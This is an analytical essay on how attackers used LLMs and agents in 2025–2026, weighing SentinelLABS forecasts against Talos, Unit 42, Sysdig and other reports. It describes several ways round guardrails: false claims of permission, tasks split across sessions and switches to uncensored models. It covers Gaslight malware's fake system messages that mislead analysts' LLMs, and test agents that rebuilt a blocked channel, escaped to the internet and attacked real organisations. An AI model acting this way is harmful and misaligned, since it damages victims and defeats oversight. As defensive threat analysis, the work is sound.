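SentinelLABS had few of the attackers' own prompts to work from in December 2025, but Cisco Talos published an analysis of many more in August 2026. Programming agents such as Claude Code and Codex keep logs on the computer where they run, and some attackers accidentally exposed theirs online (Axios, *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, 2026). In the introduction to *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, Biasini (2026) calls the sample "a significant corpus" but gives no count.

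Biasini's team found attackers writing malware, expanding criminal schemes and searching for vulnerabilities. According to CyberExperts (2026), one attacker controlled nearly 2,000 Android TVs for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic. Another was building a chatbot to cheat cryptocurrency users.

Guardrails did little to stop attackers. Usually the user claimed to have permission and the model complied. One model objected to a denial-of-service operator's requests, but only after the operator had the tools.

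People's results with the models depended heavily on what they already knew. Novices produced malicious programs that worked but did little, and they struggled to improve them. Skilled users built far more complex programs. This suggests that a model adds to an attacker's skill more than it replaces it, which is consistent with SentinelLABS's account of competent crews getting faster.

Anthropic's 2026 analysis *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* is compatible with Talos's finding, though the two seem to conflict. The least-skilled attackers in Anthropic's data used about 16 distinct techniques on average, not far below the roughly 20 used by the most skilled. But an agent can use many techniques and carry them out badly, and Anthropic counted what attackers tried, while Talos judged what they managed to build.

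The Talos sample over-represents careless attackers because it depends on files they failed to protect. It also covers only cloud-based tools, so it misses attackers who use only local models.

The logs do not measure speed, either. The closest evidence comes from a breach that Unit 42 investigated, in which human attackers used AI agents to get through a company's network in under 10 hours. CraftedSignal's *Autonomous Agentic AI-Driven Enterprise Intrusion* (2026) puts the usual time for a human red team (hired testers who imitate attackers) at about two weeks. The agents were more than eight times as fast if that means ten eight-hour days, or more than 33 times as fast if it means two weeks around the clock. However, two weeks is a typical figure, not the time a human team took on the same network.

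Automation also makes a low success rate more tolerable. In another case, an attacker with an agent running on the Chinese model DeepSeek tried to exploit more than 460 targets, partly by hand. IT Brew reports that Unit 42 could confirm only three successes, which is fewer than one in 150. That rate would discourage most people working by hand, but an agent can move on to the next target with little extra effort from the attacker.

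### How the forecasts have held up

SentinelLABS made its forecasts in December 2025 for the next 12 to 24 months, so they are only now starting to fall due.

SentinelLABS expected criminals to sell "prompt smuggling as a service", which would split up customers' malicious jobs and try another provider whenever one refused. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* reports from the Talos logs that attackers do split up their requests. Talos also saw someone abandon a model that refused and finish the job with an uncensored one. But these attackers were doing it for themselves. If guardrails are as weak as Talos found, there may be little demand for a paid way around them.

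The lab also expected malware to use local models more, and the best attackers to move to them. There is little evidence of this so far. CLOSEDQUORUM, one of the more elaborate examples from 2026, was built to call four commercial services. Axios describes the models that attackers used in the Talos research as mostly closed, but the researchers were working from cloud tools' logs, where they could hardly have found anything else.

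Attackers can also use someone else's account, which SentinelLABS's forecast did not cover. Talos saw signs of attackers using stolen company accounts and API tokens. OffSeq's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* reports that the attackers in the 10-hour breach used the victim's cloud AI. Using someone else's account gives attackers a capable model for free and, as with QUIETVAULT, hides them behind a real customer.

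Sophos recounts that Hugging Face's staff struggled to use Western frontier models to investigate the July 2026 intrusion because the guardrails blocked analysis of the malicious code. The defenders switched to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

Another forecast was that ransomware services would include automated negotiators. Global Group, which rents out ransomware, was already advertising an "AI-Assisted Chat" in mid-2025. The group claims that the feature analyzes a victim's revenue and past behavior and tailors its messages to them. The advertisement is evidence of demand, but it doesn't show that the feature works. That is hard to check, because negotiations are usually private and a victim might not know whether a person wrote the replies.

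The lab's prediction of more false claims of responsibility is just as hard to check. Impostors were already using the names of well-known gangs such as Babuk, and a false claim written by a model may look no different from one written by a person, so a rise in claims would not be enough to show that LLMs were to blame. SentinelLABS also expected AI tools for calling and spamming people to spread. AkiraBot was already an example of this cheaper kind of abuse.

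### Malware that tries to mislead an analyst's AI tool

SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (June 2026) describes Mac malware that steals browser data and a copy of the user's password store, and gives its operator a command line on the computer. SentinelLABS has high confidence that the malware belongs to a cluster of activity aligned with North Korea. The file also contains 38 fake system messages that have no effect on the victim and are meant for the security team's language model.

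Security teams increasingly use an LLM for the first check of a suspicious file. Their software marks off the file's contents so that the model can distinguish them from its instructions. Gaslight's messages imitate these markings and report problems such as an expired session, a full disk or repeated failures. A model that treated them as genuine might cut its analysis short or refuse to continue. This form of prompt injection relies mostly on false information about the model's situation rather than a direct command.

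The Gaslight malware, which SentinelLABS ties to a state-aligned group, uses a more developed version of a known tactic. SentinelLABS notes that Check Point, another security company, documented a Windows proof of concept in 2025 that tried to persuade an AI tool not to detect it. Later malware carried a single block of text for the same purpose. Gaslight uses many messages instead of one and imitates the software around the model.

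SentinelLABS did not report testing Gaslight's 38 messages on an AI tool, so it is unclear whether they work. No static scanner on VirusTotal detected the file when the lab published, but this is poor evidence that the messages work, because such scanners do not follow written instructions. SentinelLABS later examined an open-source tool designed to defeat AI-assisted analysis. It found that the tool slowed analysis without stopping it, and that its traps could help defenders detect it. Gaslight's messages could also help defenders detect Gaslight.

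Gaslight's attackers do not need an LLM for any of this, and the messages are only worth including because defenders use LLMs. Gaslight is therefore a poor test of whether LLMs make attackers more capable. An installer script in the file is better evidence that LLMs make attackers faster, because it is full of emojis and tidy comment headers, which SentinelLABS considered consistent with LLM-generated code.

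### When the model matters more than the file

Defenders look for malicious files partly because, once a security company identifies a tool and blocks it everywhere, the attacker has to spend time or money building or buying another. SentinelLABS's August 2026 essay *The Model Is the Malware* argues that agents undermine this approach. If a defender deletes the agent's program, the agent can write a new one, and if a defender blocks its connection, it can look for another route. Removing any single file therefore does little while the model is still running and has access.

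The Hugging Face intrusion is the best example. Agents in an OpenAI test used the unknown flaw to turn Artifactory, a system for storing software components, into a message board. OpenAI disrupted the channel, but the agents rebuilt it by another route and eventually reached the internet. Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of their actions, or about one every 12 seconds over two and a half days. Most of the actions had failed. In SentinelLABS's view, the agents kept going long after a human team would have given up, until they could combine several unremarkable weaknesses to break in.

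The files that HiddenLayer retrieved support the point about tools, since they included dozens of separately named tool families and four command-and-control programs. Detecting any one of them by its signature would have left the agents with many others.

SentinelLABS also tested several models on an eight-stage analysis of fast16, a sabotage program from 2005. Every group of runs produced sound technical insights, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the Hugging Face intrusion, was the only publicly available model to finish the task. In the runs that finished, the models recovered better from mistakes. When new evidence contradicted a claim, they dropped it and corrected everything that depended on it.

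A real attacker's agent behaved similarly, on a smaller scale. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes an extortion attack that the security company Sysdig attributes to an LLM agent. The agent created an administrator account on the victim's system but could not log in. Within 31 seconds, it sent new code that deleted the account and rebuilt it correctly. It then encrypted 1,342 configuration records and left a ransom note. It never saved the encryption key, so the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying.

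Scholes (2026) is less impressed in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*. In that article, Aaron Walton of the security company Expel points out that a person still directed the model, and he considers the work unskilled. Clark also found nothing novel in the individual techniques. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note is the standard example from developer documentation, but it is also a working wallet, so the model may have copied it from its training data or the operator may control it. The attacker cannot return the files and may be unable to collect the ransom, so using the model added speed but not much competence.

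The Hugging Face agents were far more capable, but no criminal was running them. No criminal was behind the other incidents in SentinelLABS's essay either, which involved models from Anthropic and Meta and agents that the UK's AI Security Institute was testing. SentinelLABS calls the four cases a small and biased sample. Check Point's *What OpenAI’s and Anthropic’s testing incidents really teach defenders* emphasises that OpenAI had also reduced its models' refusals and disabled its safety classifiers to measure what the models could do. A criminal using the same models through an ordinary account would face those safeguards, though judging by the Talos logs, they might not help much.

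Some of what looks like one agent's persistence may have come from the number of agents involved. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on the test, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that investigated the attack, found that about 1,200 of them made contact on the message board and 700 joined the attack. If those 700 carried out all of the recorded actions, each averaged only 25. Most criminals could not afford to run so many agents without stolen accounts.

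Persistence also varies from model to model. Three of Anthropic's models reached real organisations because an outside evaluator had left its test environment connected to the internet. One continued its attack, another reasoned that it was still in a simulation, and the third stopped. SentinelLABS is right that nobody should rely on a model to stop.

This evidence does not fully support the essay's conclusion that raising an attacker's costs is no longer a viable defence. JADEPUFFER got in through a known flaw in Langflow, an AI development tool, and an update would have fixed the flaw. Thousands of failed actions also leave many traces. Sophos argues that agents are bad at stealth because their training does not reward them for avoiding detection.

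SentinelLABS continued to study the Hugging Face case in *Agents at Large*, which traced the OpenAI agents' activity on the platform. In *A Sober Analysis of AI Impact*, a SentinelLABS keynote at LABScon 2026, the Harvard computer scientist James Mickens cited recent escapes from test environments to argue for hardware that isolates powerful models. Companies that run such models could use this hardware, but it would not stop a criminal from using a stolen account.

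### Where the assessments conflict

SentinelLABS's assessments differ partly because they covered different models and users. The December 2025 report covered ransomware crews and the models they had at the time, while the August 2026 essay covered newer models used by AI companies and evaluators. LLMs could have been a modest help to criminals in 2025 and still have powered the break-in at Hugging Face the following summer.

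The September and December 2025 reports are harder to reconcile, because little changed in the three months between them and both discuss MalTerminal. The December report describes more convincingly what attackers were achieving in 2025, while the September claim of a qualitative shift works better as a statement about what LLM-enabled malware could become.

The December report and the essay also conflict over persistence. Under the report's standard, which required new techniques, most of the Hugging Face intrusion was acceleration, and the newly discovered flaw was the main exception. But SentinelLABS says in the essay that a human team might never have reached some of the possibilities the agents explored. If so, the agents' speed and persistence determined whether the attack succeeded, and it makes little sense to call them faster but no more capable.

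Real attackers have started to catch up with the test agents. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic (2026) described six months of hacking operations under the heading "From assistant to orchestrator" and said that suspected state-sponsored groups were among those using Claude. In *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, Dekel and Fakterman (2026) tracked attackers whose autonomous agents used standard tools to break into several kinds of system.
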